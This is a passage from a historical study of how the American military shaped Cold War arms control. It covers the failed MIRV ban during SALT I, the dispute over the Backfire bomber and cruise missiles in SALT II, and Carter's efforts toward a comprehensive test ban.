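In the spring of 1969 Smith had proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no more missile launchers, no ABM systems and no MIRVs. Sonnenfeldt and another Kissinger aide came to support the idea. Nixon refused to let Smith present it, and when exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November he barred the delegation from raising MIRVs. The Soviets did not raise them either.

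Congress was pressing for a ban. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution from Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, calling for an immediate suspension of new offensive and defensive deployments. In March 1970, Kissinger passed on Nixon's order for four negotiating options, three of which permitted MIRVs (*National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, Kissinger 1970). Nixon at first favoured the Pentagon's option, which permitted MIRVs and required large cuts in missiles, but he grew bored with the discussion and left the choice to Kissinger.

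In April the Americans offered a MIRV ban with conditions, and the Soviets replied with a ban on different terms. Neither offer led to an agreement. On 1 December John McCloy, who chaired the president's outside advisory committee on arms control, urged Nixon to add a test ban to the Soviet terms and drop the demand for on-site inspection. His committee included experienced national security officials, among them Rusk and a former NATO commander. Kissinger (1970) replied on 24 December, thanking McCloy but expressing doubts.

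| Activity | American offer | Soviet offer | McCloy's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Production | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None | None |

The Soviet government had two good reasons to refuse the American offer. First, it considered inspectors at its missile sites too intrusive. Second, a test ban would have stopped the Soviet programme before it had a working weapon, since the Soviet Union would not test a MIRV until 1973. The United States had nearly finished testing, and its factories could have gone on building MIRVs and storing them in case the agreement collapsed.

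The Soviet offer had the opposite fault. It allowed testing, the one stage that American satellites and radar could watch. The Soviets could have perfected a MIRV through permitted tests and then built it out of sight in factories, and the United States would have had to take their word that they weren't building it.

Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger attached an inspection requirement to the proposed ban on multiple-warhead missiles so that Moscow would refuse. They had warning that it would. A State Department memo of 13 March 1970, released by the National Security Archive, said inspection of deployed warheads was "almost certainly" not negotiable and recommended relying on a ban on flight tests. McCloy's committee told Nixon in June that inspection would add very little confidence, and Kissinger's own scientific advisers agreed that American intelligence could monitor a ban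 without it.

Other evidence makes the motive less certain. The Chiefs had been asking for inspection since 1967, so nobody invented the demand in 1970 to ruin the talks. In June 1969 Nixon told his National Security Council to bring up on-site inspection and to get something in return for dropping it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. He was describing a bargaining chip, but he never traded it. McCloy pointed out in December 1970 that the United States had still not offered a MIRV ban without inspection. Whatever Nixon first intended, the demand worked as an unacceptable condition, and the White House was responsible for keeping it.

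### What the Pentagon gained from the deadlock

The Pentagon gained the time it needed, and the United States finished its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970. After that, a ban on tests alone offered the Soviets no benefit. The MIRV programme also became more valuable once the talks turned to freezing the number of launchers. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points for defending the agreements, admitted that the United States had "no ongoing program but MIRV" among its offensive weapons.

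Military leaders had wanted this outcome from the beginning. In 1969 General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Secretary Melvin Laird that a test ban was "a limit on technology which is neither desirable nor feasible". In the *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, he also wrote that a ban could prevent the United States from developing hedges against cheating. The argument about cheating concerns verification, but the objection to limiting technology would apply to any ban, as would the Chiefs' earlier case for testing nuclear weapons in all environments.

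The Pentagon's main worry about cheating was that the Soviets would secretly turn air-defence missiles into ABMs, which might then stop American missiles with single warheads. McCloy's committee had studied this danger and called it largely theoretical, since limits on upgrading air-defence missiles could make it very small. The Pentagon also had a more political worry. In July 1970 Laird's deputy, David Packard, told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviets kept ABM defences around Moscow. The official purpose of MIRVs was to get through such defences, so a total ABM ban would have removed the argument for them.

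Laird and Packard had less success with ABMs because Congress stood in their way. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how their position changed with support in Congress. They first wanted 12 American sites. In August 1969 the Senate tied on funding for the first phase, which passed only with the vice president's vote, so they switched to a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to what Congress was likely to fund at home. A year later Congress seemed more willing to provide money, and they began asking for four American sites to one Soviet site. Next they wanted interceptors beside every missile silo, with the Soviets still confined to Moscow, but even Nixon refused. Laird was still trying to change the American position in April 1972, according to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

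The final treaty set equal numerical limits for both countries, but the Pentagon also gained from its other terms. The United States could operate ABM sites, test components at agreed ranges and continue research on exotic technologies that it could not test or deploy. It could also withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at risk. Smith's side would have preferred to ban testing too, because that would have been easier to verify. Maurer sees the treaty as a successful compromise between people who disagreed about its purpose. Some of its terms could also count as mild hollowing out, although the treaty did limit deployment.

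### Smith's account against Kissinger's

In their memoirs, Smith mainly blamed the American military for the lack of a serious attempt at a ban, and Kissinger blamed the Soviets.

Kissinger had been making this complaint for years before he wrote his memoirs. In December 1970 he wrote to McCloy that Soviet negotiators had been "extremely coy" when the Americans probed them, and that their offer seemed to be a formality. The Soviets had stayed silent on MIRVs in Helsinki, and their counteroffer would have let them test freely. The Soviet government does not seem to have been desperate for a ban, and it may have wanted to catch up first.

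But Kissinger was judging the Soviet response to an offer that his own government had expected Moscow to dislike. *Special SALT BriefNotes* repeated his case in 1972. The notes said that the United States had wanted to limit testing and deployment because these were the "most verifiable activities", and that the Soviets had refused the inspection needed to verify their own proposal. They left out that the American offer had also required inspection, which weakens his case. McCloy thought the Soviets had never rejected a ban on both testing and production that required no inspectors. No American negotiator offered them those terms, so nobody knows how they would have answered.

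Smith was therefore right that his government did not seriously try. His explanation is less convincing, because the president and his national security adviser needed no persuading. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon against even a temporary halt to tests because it would limit his options. Nixon gave his order not to concede on MIRVs in a private telephone call, where he had no need to flatter the Chiefs.

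The papers of Laird and of Wheeler's successor, Admiral Thomas Moorer, do not prove Smith's point about the military. Michael Krepon's *SALT’s Rise and Fall* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) quotes two memos from July 1971. Laird warned that Soviet missile programmes "could mean the end of U.S. sufficiency and parity". Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, standing in for Moorer, told Laird that the Chiefs feared the United States would be "frozen in a position of serious strategic inferiority". Both men were alarmed by the growth of Soviet forces and by a freeze that would favour the Soviet Union. They wrote more than a year after the MIRV offers had failed, when American tests were already over. The memos are good evidence that the Pentagon disliked the emerging agreement, but they do little to explain why it left out MIRVs.

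Kieninger reads a June 1969 memo as an admission by Laird, the defence secretary, that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, and says he changed his mind by September. Laird was more guarded in the *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President’s Assistant*, where he wanted to discuss whether the United States "could, under some circumstances, eventually accept a MIRV ban". Either way, Laird may have been more open to a ban than the president was for a few months.

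Nixon did not want a ban. Miller thought he and Kissinger passed one up at least partly because Laird and the Chiefs would have demanded too much in return for their support, but those demands would hardly have mattered to a president who didn't want the ban anyway. Fear of the Senate does not explain the outcome either, since 72 senators voted for Brooke's resolution, though senators can back a resolution more easily than a treaty.

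### The price of support

In return for supporting the agreements that Nixon did sign, Laird and Moorer demanded weapons that included the Trident submarine, a new bomber and cruise missiles. Laird told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "peace cannot be bought cheaply". As with Kennedy's safeguards in 1963, the Chiefs gained programmes outside the text, but this time the programmes were strategic weapons, the kind of arms that the talks were meant to restrain.

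It is hard to say how much Nixon gave up. He wanted new weapons too, and the Pentagon had been planning a new missile submarine before the agreements were signed. The Soviet lead in launchers gave him a political reason to spend. In May 1972 a White House official predicted that most Americans would ask why the country had no missile-building programme of its own if it needed one. The Chiefs may have been asking for weapons programmes that the president already meant to fund. Their demand still made the programmes harder to cancel, because a president or Congress that dropped them later would be breaking a promise.

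The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and the Interim Agreement also drew only two votes against. Krepon finds it remarkable that agreements so deeply opposed inside the government passed so easily. The promised weapons help explain why the agreements met so little resistance in the votes.

### Senator Jackson and the negotiators

Senator Henry "Scoop" Jackson, a Washington Democrat and a leading critic of the agreements, had no confidence in General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs on the SALT delegation. Kissinger let Jackson choose Allison's successor in return for his support for the ABM Treaty. The successor, General Edward Rowny, described the episode in an oral history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Representative, Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)*. He recalled that Moorer wanted an admiral in the job and said that someone else would choose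 his representative "over my dead body". The next day Moorer told Rowny, "I'm dead," because Nixon had approved the deal.

Rowny, a friend of Jackson's, heard about the bargain from others, so his account of its terms is secondhand. But he spoke to Moorer directly, and he says he had not wanted the post. Smith and other senior arms control officials also left the government in 1973, in a wider clear-out that Jackson had pressed for. Allison's removal is unusual among these cases because the military lost too, when a senator overruled the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on who should speak for the Chiefs. Members of the next delegation could see that helping to negotiate an agreement might end a career, even after the Senate had approved it almost unanimously.

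### The warhead race after 1972

In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the Interim Agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. His deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the permitted American missiles accounted for about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviets. On those figures, the agreement looked favorable to the United States even though it allowed the Americans fewer missiles.

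The Soviets tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in 1974. They then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles, which were larger than the American ones and could carry more. These additions and the American MIRVs account for much of the growth in warheads that Miller described.

Kissinger came to see unlimited MIRVs as a problem sooner than he had told the Senate to expect. In April 1973 he warned Nixon that they could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. The following month he proposed to Brezhnev that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had already deployed. Brezhnev flatly refused. That August Kissinger told the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The two governments first agreed on a limit at Vladivostok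 in November 1974, allowing each side 1,320 MIRVed missiles.

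## SALT II and the limits of military support, 1974 to 1980

The Vladivostok accord of November 1974 set the terms for a future treaty, SALT II. The United States and the Soviet Union could each have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry MIRVs. President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev expected their negotiators to finish the treaty within about a year, but early in 1976 the Pentagon opposed a compromise and Ford dropped it. President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. The Joint Chiefs endorsed it, but the Senate never voted on it.

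### The Backfire and the cruise missile

The accord did not settle how to count two new weapons. The Soviet Union was building a swing-wing bomber that NATO called the Backfire, and the United States was developing long-range cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar.

Croker recounts in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* that the Pentagon was worried about the Backfire before the Vladivostok summit. In 1973 Paul Nitze, who represented the defence secretary's office at the talks, tried to get the Backfire discussed as a heavy bomber, and Henry Kissinger told the delegation to drop the subject. Straight after the summit Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire would not count towards the 2,400 limit. Senator Jackson objected that it might reach the United States on a suicide mission. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, then spent seven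 hours with a group of experts and could not talk them out of calling the Backfire a heavy bomber. In March 1975 the American delegation had a draft treaty ready that listed it as one.

The Soviets had their own reasons to fear cruise missiles. Kissinger pointed out in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* that a missile with a range of 2,500 kilometres could reach all of European Russia from Western Europe. A missile limited to 600 kilometres could not reach the Soviet Union from there. Moscow wanted to ban most longer-range versions, but range was hard to verify. In the minutes filed with Scowcroft's *Talking Points for Today's NSC Meeting on SALT* (1976), Fred Ikle, the director of the arms control agency, warned that a missile the Soviets declared as a 600-kilometre weapon might fly 1,500 kilometres on a higher path. By then Brent Scowcroft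 had replaced Kissinger as national security adviser, and Kissinger had stayed on as secretary of state.

### How far could the Backfire fly?

A bomber's radius is the distance it can fly out and still get home, so its one-way range is about double. The negotiators counted a range of 5,500 kilometres or more as intercontinental. That is roughly the distance from the north-eastern United States to the north-western Soviet Union. In January 1976 Brezhnev gave the Backfire bomber's radius as 2,200 kilometres, which implies a one-way range of about 4,400, too short to count as intercontinental.

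In the papers for Scowcroft's *National Security Council Meeting* (1976), the CIA estimated that the Backfire bomber had a radius of 5,125 kilometres with a light bomb load and no supersonic flight, or a one-way range of about 10,250 kilometres. A one-way flight would put the whole United States within reach, although the crew would then have to head for northern Canada or ditch at sea. Because supersonic flight burns fuel so quickly, the CIA's figures dropped to between 1,000 and 3,500 kilometres for a mission that included some. The relevant range therefore depended on which mission the Soviets had in mind, which engineers could not determine. Croker reports that disagreements between the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency convinced the chief American negotiator, Alexis Johnson, that his case was weak.

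The agencies also disagreed about how much the bomber added to Soviet forces. On 8 January 1976 William Colby, the CIA director, showed Ford a chart for 1980 on which the Backfire made little difference. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that by 1985 about 500 Backfires would supply 30 to 40 percent of the Soviet force's total explosive power. According to the Ford Library's *Minutes, National Security Council Meeting* (1976), Ford called Brown's chart startling and was surprised not to have seen it before. The different years explained part of the gap, but Donald Rumsfeld, who had succeeded Schlesinger, noticed that doubling Colby's figure still left it far below Brown's. Kissinger objected that Brown's figure assumed the Soviets would send every Backfire against the United States.

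The minutes of January and February 1976 show what each agency wanted.

| Agency | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Limit Backfires separately, in exchange for a limit on cruise missile ships | Moscow would never count the Backfire as a heavy bomber |
| Defense secretary's office | Count the Backfire or, by February, postpone the question | Exempting it would leave the next treaty without a definition of a heavy bomber |
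| Joint Chiefs | Count the Backfire if possible, and give up as little cruise missile capability as possible | Cruise missiles gave the United States leverage |
| Navy | Put cruise missiles on submarines | Most surface ships would lose guns or helicopters to make room |
| CIA | The Backfire could reach the United States | Flight data, although Colby did not expect the Soviets to use their naval Backfires that way |
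| Arms control agency | Allow more time | Nobody yet knew how to verify cruise missile limits |
| National Security Council staff | Support Kissinger's exchange for five years | It would expire just as American cruise missiles were ready |

### The meetings of January 1976

One of Ford's options, Option IV, would count new Backfires towards the 2,400 limit. Option III would put them under a separate limit of about 300 and let the United States put cruise missiles on perhaps 50 surface ships. Kissinger thought Option IV was better for the United States but saw no chance that Moscow would accept it, since the Soviets would have to scrap about 700 existing weapons to make room. On 15 January Ford said that Option III was "the place to end up" and that he was willing to defend it politically, according to the Ford Library's record of the conversation.

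Four days later Rumsfeld and Brown raised doubts about Option III but did not reject it. Rumsfeld said nobody could yet know how many ships would carry cruise missiles, and that a bad agreement would be worse than none. Kissinger, who was about to leave for Moscow, said he would not be "the fall guy for this group" and asked whether everyone accepted a limit of 40 to 50 ships. Brown thought that was reasonable and probably defensible. Kissinger also suggested a five-year version with 250 or 275 Backfires and 25 ships. He said it would not constrain the United States at all, because the Navy would not have 25 ships ready by 1982.

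On 21 January Kissinger discussed the five-year version with Brezhnev, and the National Security Council met in Washington to consider it. Rumsfeld and Brown were absent, as Ford had apparently expected when he planned the meeting. William Clements, Rumsfeld's deputy, and Admiral James Holloway, the head of the Navy, stood in for them. Holloway told Ford that the Navy had no programme to put cruise missiles on surface ships and might have six ships carrying them by 1982. Ford said he was "dumbfounded", because the Pentagon had supported a version of Option IV that counted those ships towards the MIRV ceiling. Holloway explained that the Navy disliked the idea and had hoped that counting the ships would help kill it.

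Kissinger was furious when the news reached him in Moscow. In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President's Assistant* (1976), he complained that the Chiefs had first wanted hundreds of ships and now wanted only eight. He told Scowcroft that he would reach no agreement in Moscow under these conditions and asked Ford to "lay down the law". In *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt)* (1976), Sonnenfeldt and Hyland, two aides with him in Moscow, called the Pentagon's performance outrageous.

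Holloway's numbers should not have shocked Kissinger, though, because he had told Ford two days earlier that the Navy would have few ships by 1982. Kissinger thought this made the deal attractive, since the United States would give up nothing, but Holloway thought it made the deal look unequal. 250 Backfires with four bombs each could carry 1,000 warheads, while 25 ships with eight missiles each could carry only 200. Clements said the ratio was backwards and ought to be 250 ships to 25 bombers.

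Neither man compared the deal with having no deal. Colby expected the Soviets to have about 340 Backfires by 1982. A limit of 250 would therefore have kept about 90 bombers out of service, in return for a limit on ships that the Navy did not plan to equip. Ford seems to have seen this. He ended the meeting by noting that the Soviets were already producing the Backfire, while the United States was not yet producing cruise missiles.

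### Ford chooses delay

Brezhnev refused any numerical limit on Backfires, whether within the overall ceiling of 2,400 or separate from it. After a long Politburo meeting, he offered assurances that the bomber would not get intercontinental capability. He would also consider lowering the ceiling to 2,300 or below if the Americans accepted a 600-kilometre range limit on ship- and land-based cruise missiles. Kissinger came home thinking a deal was still possible. According to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976), he called the meeting of 21 January a disgrace but told Ford that he could probably get another set of small concessions.

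On 11 February Rumsfeld argued for deferral, which meant signing what the two sides had already agreed and leaving the Backfire and most cruise missiles for later. He called it the most honest course. Ford asked Brown whether the military could accept either deferral or a plan to exempt the Backfire in return for cuts in heavy Soviet missiles. Brown said no. He explained that the Chiefs still wanted to count the Backfire but could "slide to deferral" if that proved impossible, and he thought deferral would be a good position for the United States. Kissinger mentioned that a State Department option with good prospects in Moscow was off the list because the military did not support it. The option disappeared before anyone had to argue against it in front of the president, which is the clearest sign in the Ford papers of the Pentagon's influence.

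Kissinger warned that the Soviets had rejected deferral three times, but he thought a longer delay might interest them because it would keep American cruise missiles out of service for longer. According to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976), he proposed a delay until October 1981, while Rumsfeld wanted to finish the postponed talks by October 1977. Ford settled on January 1979, shortly before the United States expected to deploy the missiles. His offer went to the Soviet ambassador on 16 February. "I don't think it has much chance," he told Ikle that morning, according to a footnote to Ford's *Note From President Ford to the Soviet Leadership*.

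Brezhnev rejected the proposed delay in March. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Ford* (1976), he objected that the United States could keep testing and producing cruise missiles during the delay, and that they would be harder to ban once they existed. He also complained, correctly, that the Americans had backed away from a permanent ban on long-range cruise missiles aboard submarines, which they had accepted in January. Ford's advisers were still reviewing the old offers on 30 July, according to minutes at the Ford Library, but Ford left office without a treaty.

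### The Pentagon or Reagan?

Reagan's challenge to Ford is a poor explanation for the confusion in January 1976, although it had begun in November 1975 and Reagan attacked Ford's policy towards the Soviet Union. Ford had just said he would defend Option III politically, and on 19 January he told his advisers that he expected a "tough political atmosphere" but could win if the agreement was sound. *Hold the SALT*, a chapter of Rumsfeld's memoirs, lists a televised address that Reagan gave on 31 March, two weeks after Brezhnev's refusal.

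Ford's primary campaign explains the February offer better. Eight days before the New Hampshire primary, which he won by fewer than 1,400 votes, Ford sent an offer that he expected to fail. Meeting minutes are weak evidence on this, since a president has little reason to discuss his primary opponent in front of a note-taker. Ford later blamed the Pentagon's attitude in the political climate of 1976, and the two causes are hard to separate. A defence secretary who told the Senate he doubted the treaty would have given Reagan an issue, so the threat to withhold an endorsement had more influence in an election year.

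Either cause can explain only so much, because the Soviets also resisted. Kissinger had already discussed his numbers with Brezhnev by the time Holloway spoke, and Brezhnev refused to limit Backfires for his own reasons. The Pentagon's opposition mattered most afterwards, when it pushed Ford towards a proposal that the Soviets had rejected before. The Pentagon withheld its endorsement more than it blocked an agreement outright.

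### Brezhnev and his generals

Brezhnev also had to satisfy his military. At Vladivostok he had accepted equal ceilings without counting American aircraft based in Europe, which could hit the Soviet Union. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, objected and that Brezhnev had to argue him down by telephone. Soviet officials told the Americans that Brezhnev had spilled "political blood" for the accord. They had a motive to say so, because it made further concessions sound impossible. But the CIA also thought Brezhnev felt he had already conceded more than Ford.

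The Soviet General Staff, which planned the armed forces' operations, had more control over military information than the Joint Chiefs did. During SALT I, one of its senior officers, General Nikolai Ogarkov, asked the Americans not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians. Soviet diplomats therefore had little information of their own with which to question the military's advice. Kissinger once asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, how many members of the Politburo understood SALT. Gromyko said four. Kissinger, who did not think Gromyko himself understood it, assumed that number was too high.

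The dispute over the Backfire bomber's range shows pressure running from the leader to the military. When Kissinger questioned Brezhnev's figure of 2,200 kilometres, Brezhnev passed the question to General Mikhail Kozlov of the General Staff, who raised it only to 2,400 for a flight at higher altitude. Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1976) gave Ford Kissinger's report that official military estimates supported Brezhnev's claim. Three weeks later, Kissinger told Ford that Kozlov had not wanted to contradict his leader. The General Staff may have set the Soviet position on the Backfire and Brezhnev may have defended it, but this exchange is not evidence of that.

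### The Chiefs support Carter's treaty

Carter began badly with the Joint Chiefs. At a briefing in December 1976, before he took office, he asked what it would take to cut the American arsenal to about 200 missiles. General Brown was speechless, and some of the officers present leaked the story to Congress within hours (Mini 2010, *Forced Conversion*). In March 1977 Carter sent Moscow a proposal for deep cuts, which Brezhnev rejected as a departure from the Vladivostok agreement. Carter also cancelled the B-1 bomber.

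The treaty Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979 stayed close to the Vladivostok numbers. The ceiling began at 2,400 and was to fall to 2,250. The Backfire did not count toward it, but the Soviets promised in a separate statement to build no more than 30 a year and not to give it intercontinental capability. A protocol banned deploying long-range cruise missiles on ships, submarines or land until the end of 1981 but allowed tests. The result resembled the deferral Brezhnev had refused in 1976, with an end date close to the one Kissinger had wanted. Rumsfeld's preferred approach was therefore more negotiable than Kissinger had thought, although perhaps not on Rumsfeld's timetable.

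In 1976 the Chiefs had wanted to count the Backfire, but in 1979 they all supported a treaty that left it out. Mini describes a bargain in which they accepted fewer nuclear arms in return for more defence money. The Chiefs wanted steady growth in the defence budget and new strategic weapons, above all the MX, a large missile with ten warheads. Carter approved the MX less than two weeks before the signing. In the Senate hearings that July, the Chiefs called the treaty a "modest but useful" step and warned that the United States still had to modernise its forces.

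This was a weak way to win support for the treaty, because the Chiefs had to justify the programmes they wanted by explaining how fast Soviet forces were growing, and the treaty's opponents were making the same argument. Mini finds that the Chiefs' frank testimony about Carter's budgets encouraged an alliance between officers and members of Congress that defeated many of his defence plans. Some senators used the treaty to demand more military spending, asking for real growth of 5 percent a year.

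Critics also had military witnesses. General Rowny, the Chiefs' representative at the talks, retired in protest and testified against the treaty, which his former superiors supported. Opponents stressed the Backfire bomber, although Croker did not consider it one of the treaty's major issues. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only 9 votes to 6. In December the Armed Services Committee voted 10 to 0, with seven members abstaining, to adopt a report that found the treaty as it stood to be against the national interest.

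Events outside the negotiations then stalled ratification. In late summer the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate's work, and in November Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. Carter had put off a nuclear test ban partly to protect SALT II, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, he asked the Senate to postpone the vote. It is impossible to know whether he would have won the necessary 67 votes without the invasion, but the committee votes suggest that he was already struggling to get them.

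The Chiefs' support was worth less in 1979 than in 1963 or 1972, because too many senators had other reasons to vote no. Under the earlier formula, if an endorsement raises the chance of ratification only from 30 to 40 percent, a leader should give up no more than a quarter of the treaty's value to get it. Carter could not have known the odds so precisely, and he could hardly have gone to the Senate without the Chiefs. None of the three presidents sought ratification over the Chiefs' open opposition, so we cannot tell from these cases whether a treaty could have passed that way.

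Carter's concessions to the military did not depend on the Senate's vote on SALT II. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly observed the treaty's limits without ratifying it until 1986, when Reagan abandoned them. The first MX missiles entered service the same year.

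## Carter's attempt at a comprehensive test ban, 1977 to 1980

President Jimmy Carter came closer to a ban on all nuclear tests than Kennedy had. Alan Neidle, who served on the American delegation, estimated that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of a treaty text by the end of 1977. Over the next nine months, Carter cut the treaty's proposed duration from unlimited to five years and then to three. He was trying to win over the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department, which had taken over the weapons laboratories from the Atomic Energy Commission. He never got a treaty to sign, and Soviet resistance was much less of a reason for his failure than for Kennedy's.

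### What Moscow conceded

Four days after his inauguration, Carter called for an end to all nuclear explosions, to slow the arms race and discourage other countries from building the bomb. India had set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974, and American officials feared that a second one would spur Pakistan's weapons programme. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard 2012), a Columbia University thesis that draws on more than 75 newly declassified documents, reports that India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, was willing to give up such explosions if the nuclear powers did the same.

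The Soviet Union wanted to keep using nuclear explosions for canals and oil fields. Carter's negotiators refused because they knew of no way to stop the Soviets from learning about weapons in the process. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, and Paul Warnke, the director of the arms control agency, noticed that the head of the Soviet delegation also ran the Soviet programme of peaceful explosions. They advised Carter to take the issue to his superiors. On 2 November 1977 Leonid Brezhnev gave way and proposed a three-year treaty banning weapons tests, with a moratorium on peaceful explosions for the same period. He also agreed that the treaty could take effect without China and France, although it would lapse after three years if they had not joined.

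In January 1978, the Americans stopped asking for compulsory inspections and agreed that either side could request an inspection and the other could refuse. This conceded little, since a government hiding a test would have turned away compulsory inspectors too. The two sides were also discussing unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, writes that American negotiators persuaded the Soviets to accept a treaty of indefinite length, but Leonard's documents show only that the Americans were still asking for one in December.

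### From unlimited to three years

Carter's terms changed twice in 1978.

| | End of 1977 | 20 May 1978 | July 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited, with a right to withdraw after three to five years if China and France kept testing | Five years | Three years |
| Afterwards | Ban continues | Safety and reliability tests resume unless other methods have proved good enough | Testing resumes unless other methods have proved good enough |
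| Seismic stations in the Soviet Union | Number undecided | 15, proposed in June | 10 |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban from the start. In March 1977 they told the defence secretary that it was not in the country's interest, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980). Their opposition had little effect on the talks that year. In the spring of 1978 Donald Kerr, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes, testified against the ban before a House committee, although Carter supported it.

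The idea of a five-year treaty came from people who wanted a ban. David Owen, the British foreign secretary, suggested it in late April, partly because he worried about Britain's own warheads. Jerome Kahan, a State Department official, recommended it to Warnke on 1 May as a way to avoid problems with the American stockpile. The next day it was discussed by the Special Coordination Committee, a group of senior officials under Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, everyone except the Chiefs could support a fixed term. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wanted the government to declare that it planned to resume testing afterwards. This declaration would help the laboratories keep their staff, and supporters of the ban would have to make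 the case for extending it.

Carter adopted the five-year term on 20 May but refused the Chiefs' request for small tests while the treaty lasted. Burr writes that the change caused consternation in Moscow, but Vance reported to Carter on 8 June that the chief Soviet negotiator had called the new offer "a turning point in the talks". The Soviets soon extended their moratorium on peaceful explosions to five years.

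Burr reports that James Schlesinger, now energy secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the laboratory directors complained that they had been left out of the decision. Their complaint is hard to accept in full, because Kerr and General David Jones, the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had both attended the 2 May meeting, where the Energy Department agreed that it could "live with" a five-year ban. On 12 June Schlesinger told the committee that if Carter would not allow kiloton tests, the laboratories' ability to keep their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that Brzezinski's deputy offered to ask Carter whether he wanted to reopen the question.

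On 6 July Jones and Kerr argued for a three-year treaty, and Brzezinski and Harold Brown asked whether every agency would then support it. All agreed to, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff kept their reservations. By 11 July Carter had accepted the three-year term. Brzezinski wrote up the new terms in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*. They also allowed experiments with a nuclear yield below that of 100 pounds of explosive. Carter wrote "ok. J" in the corner of the draft.

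Unlike in 1963, the concession made to win support weakened the treaty itself, so the Soviets had to accept it too. It also failed to win over the Energy Department. In August Kerr told Congress that the department would support the treaty if testing resumed automatically after three years. Leonard calls this a new condition, but it was close to what the department had asked for in May.

### Could anyone trust old warheads?

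The argument over the three-year limit was mostly about ageing warheads. A warhead may spend decades in storage while its metals corrode and its explosives and adhesives change. Engineers can replace a faulty part, but a small change in a part can affect how the weapon explodes. The Chiefs said they needed small underground tests to find and correct such faults, and to fit existing warheads to new missiles. Kerr said the Energy Department could certify the stockpile only with tests of three to five kilotons.

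On 15 June 1978 the directors of the two main laboratories, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, met Carter and objected to a five-year ban on all nuclear tests. When considering a permanent ban earlier, they had advised that they could not maintain adequate confidence in the weapons without testing. Agnew boasted in a 1981 interview that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind. The timing only partly supports this claim. Carter did cut the term to three years within a month of the meeting, but he had already given up on a permanent ban in May, and he never agreed to allow kiloton tests.

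Three scientists with long experience of the same weapons wrote to Carter on 15 August to disagree. Norris Bradbury had directed Los Alamos for 25 years, Carson Mark had headed its theoretical division, and Richard Garwin had consulted there since 1950. Hans Bethe, whose panel had advised Eisenhower on a test ban, endorsed their letter. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for the ban, printed it in its October newsletter, *Sunset Law on Federal Employees*.

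The scientists explained in their letter that the laboratories had always checked old weapons mainly by taking them apart and inspecting them, and by firing them with inert material in place of the nuclear fuel. The laboratories had very rarely exploded one to see if it still worked. The scientists knew of almost no fault that had required a nuclear test to fix. Engineers could rebuild the part exactly, make a minor change after careful review, or substitute a design that had already passed its tests. To fix a fault in a Polaris missile warhead, the scientists wrote, the laboratories had replaced the whole nuclear system when a different surface treatment on one component would have been enough.

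Kerr's best reply was that people at the laboratories, under pressure, might put new designs or badly reasoned changes into the stockpile, and nobody would discover the mistake. He admitted to the Federation that no stockpiled weapon had deteriorated so far that it would not work. The scientists answered that the laboratories should stop making improvements they could not test.

Testing had never measured reliability statistically. Officials would have had to fire 29 randomly chosen warheads of one type without a failure to be 95 percent sure that at least 90 percent of that type would explode. If only 90 percent worked, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be just under 5 percent. Brzezinski put the entire American programme at an average of 25 tests a year, and Kerr counted only about a dozen stockpile tests in 30 years. A single test could still expose a design flaw shared by every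 warhead of a type, and designers also used tests to check their own judgement.

### Why Carter could not easily judge

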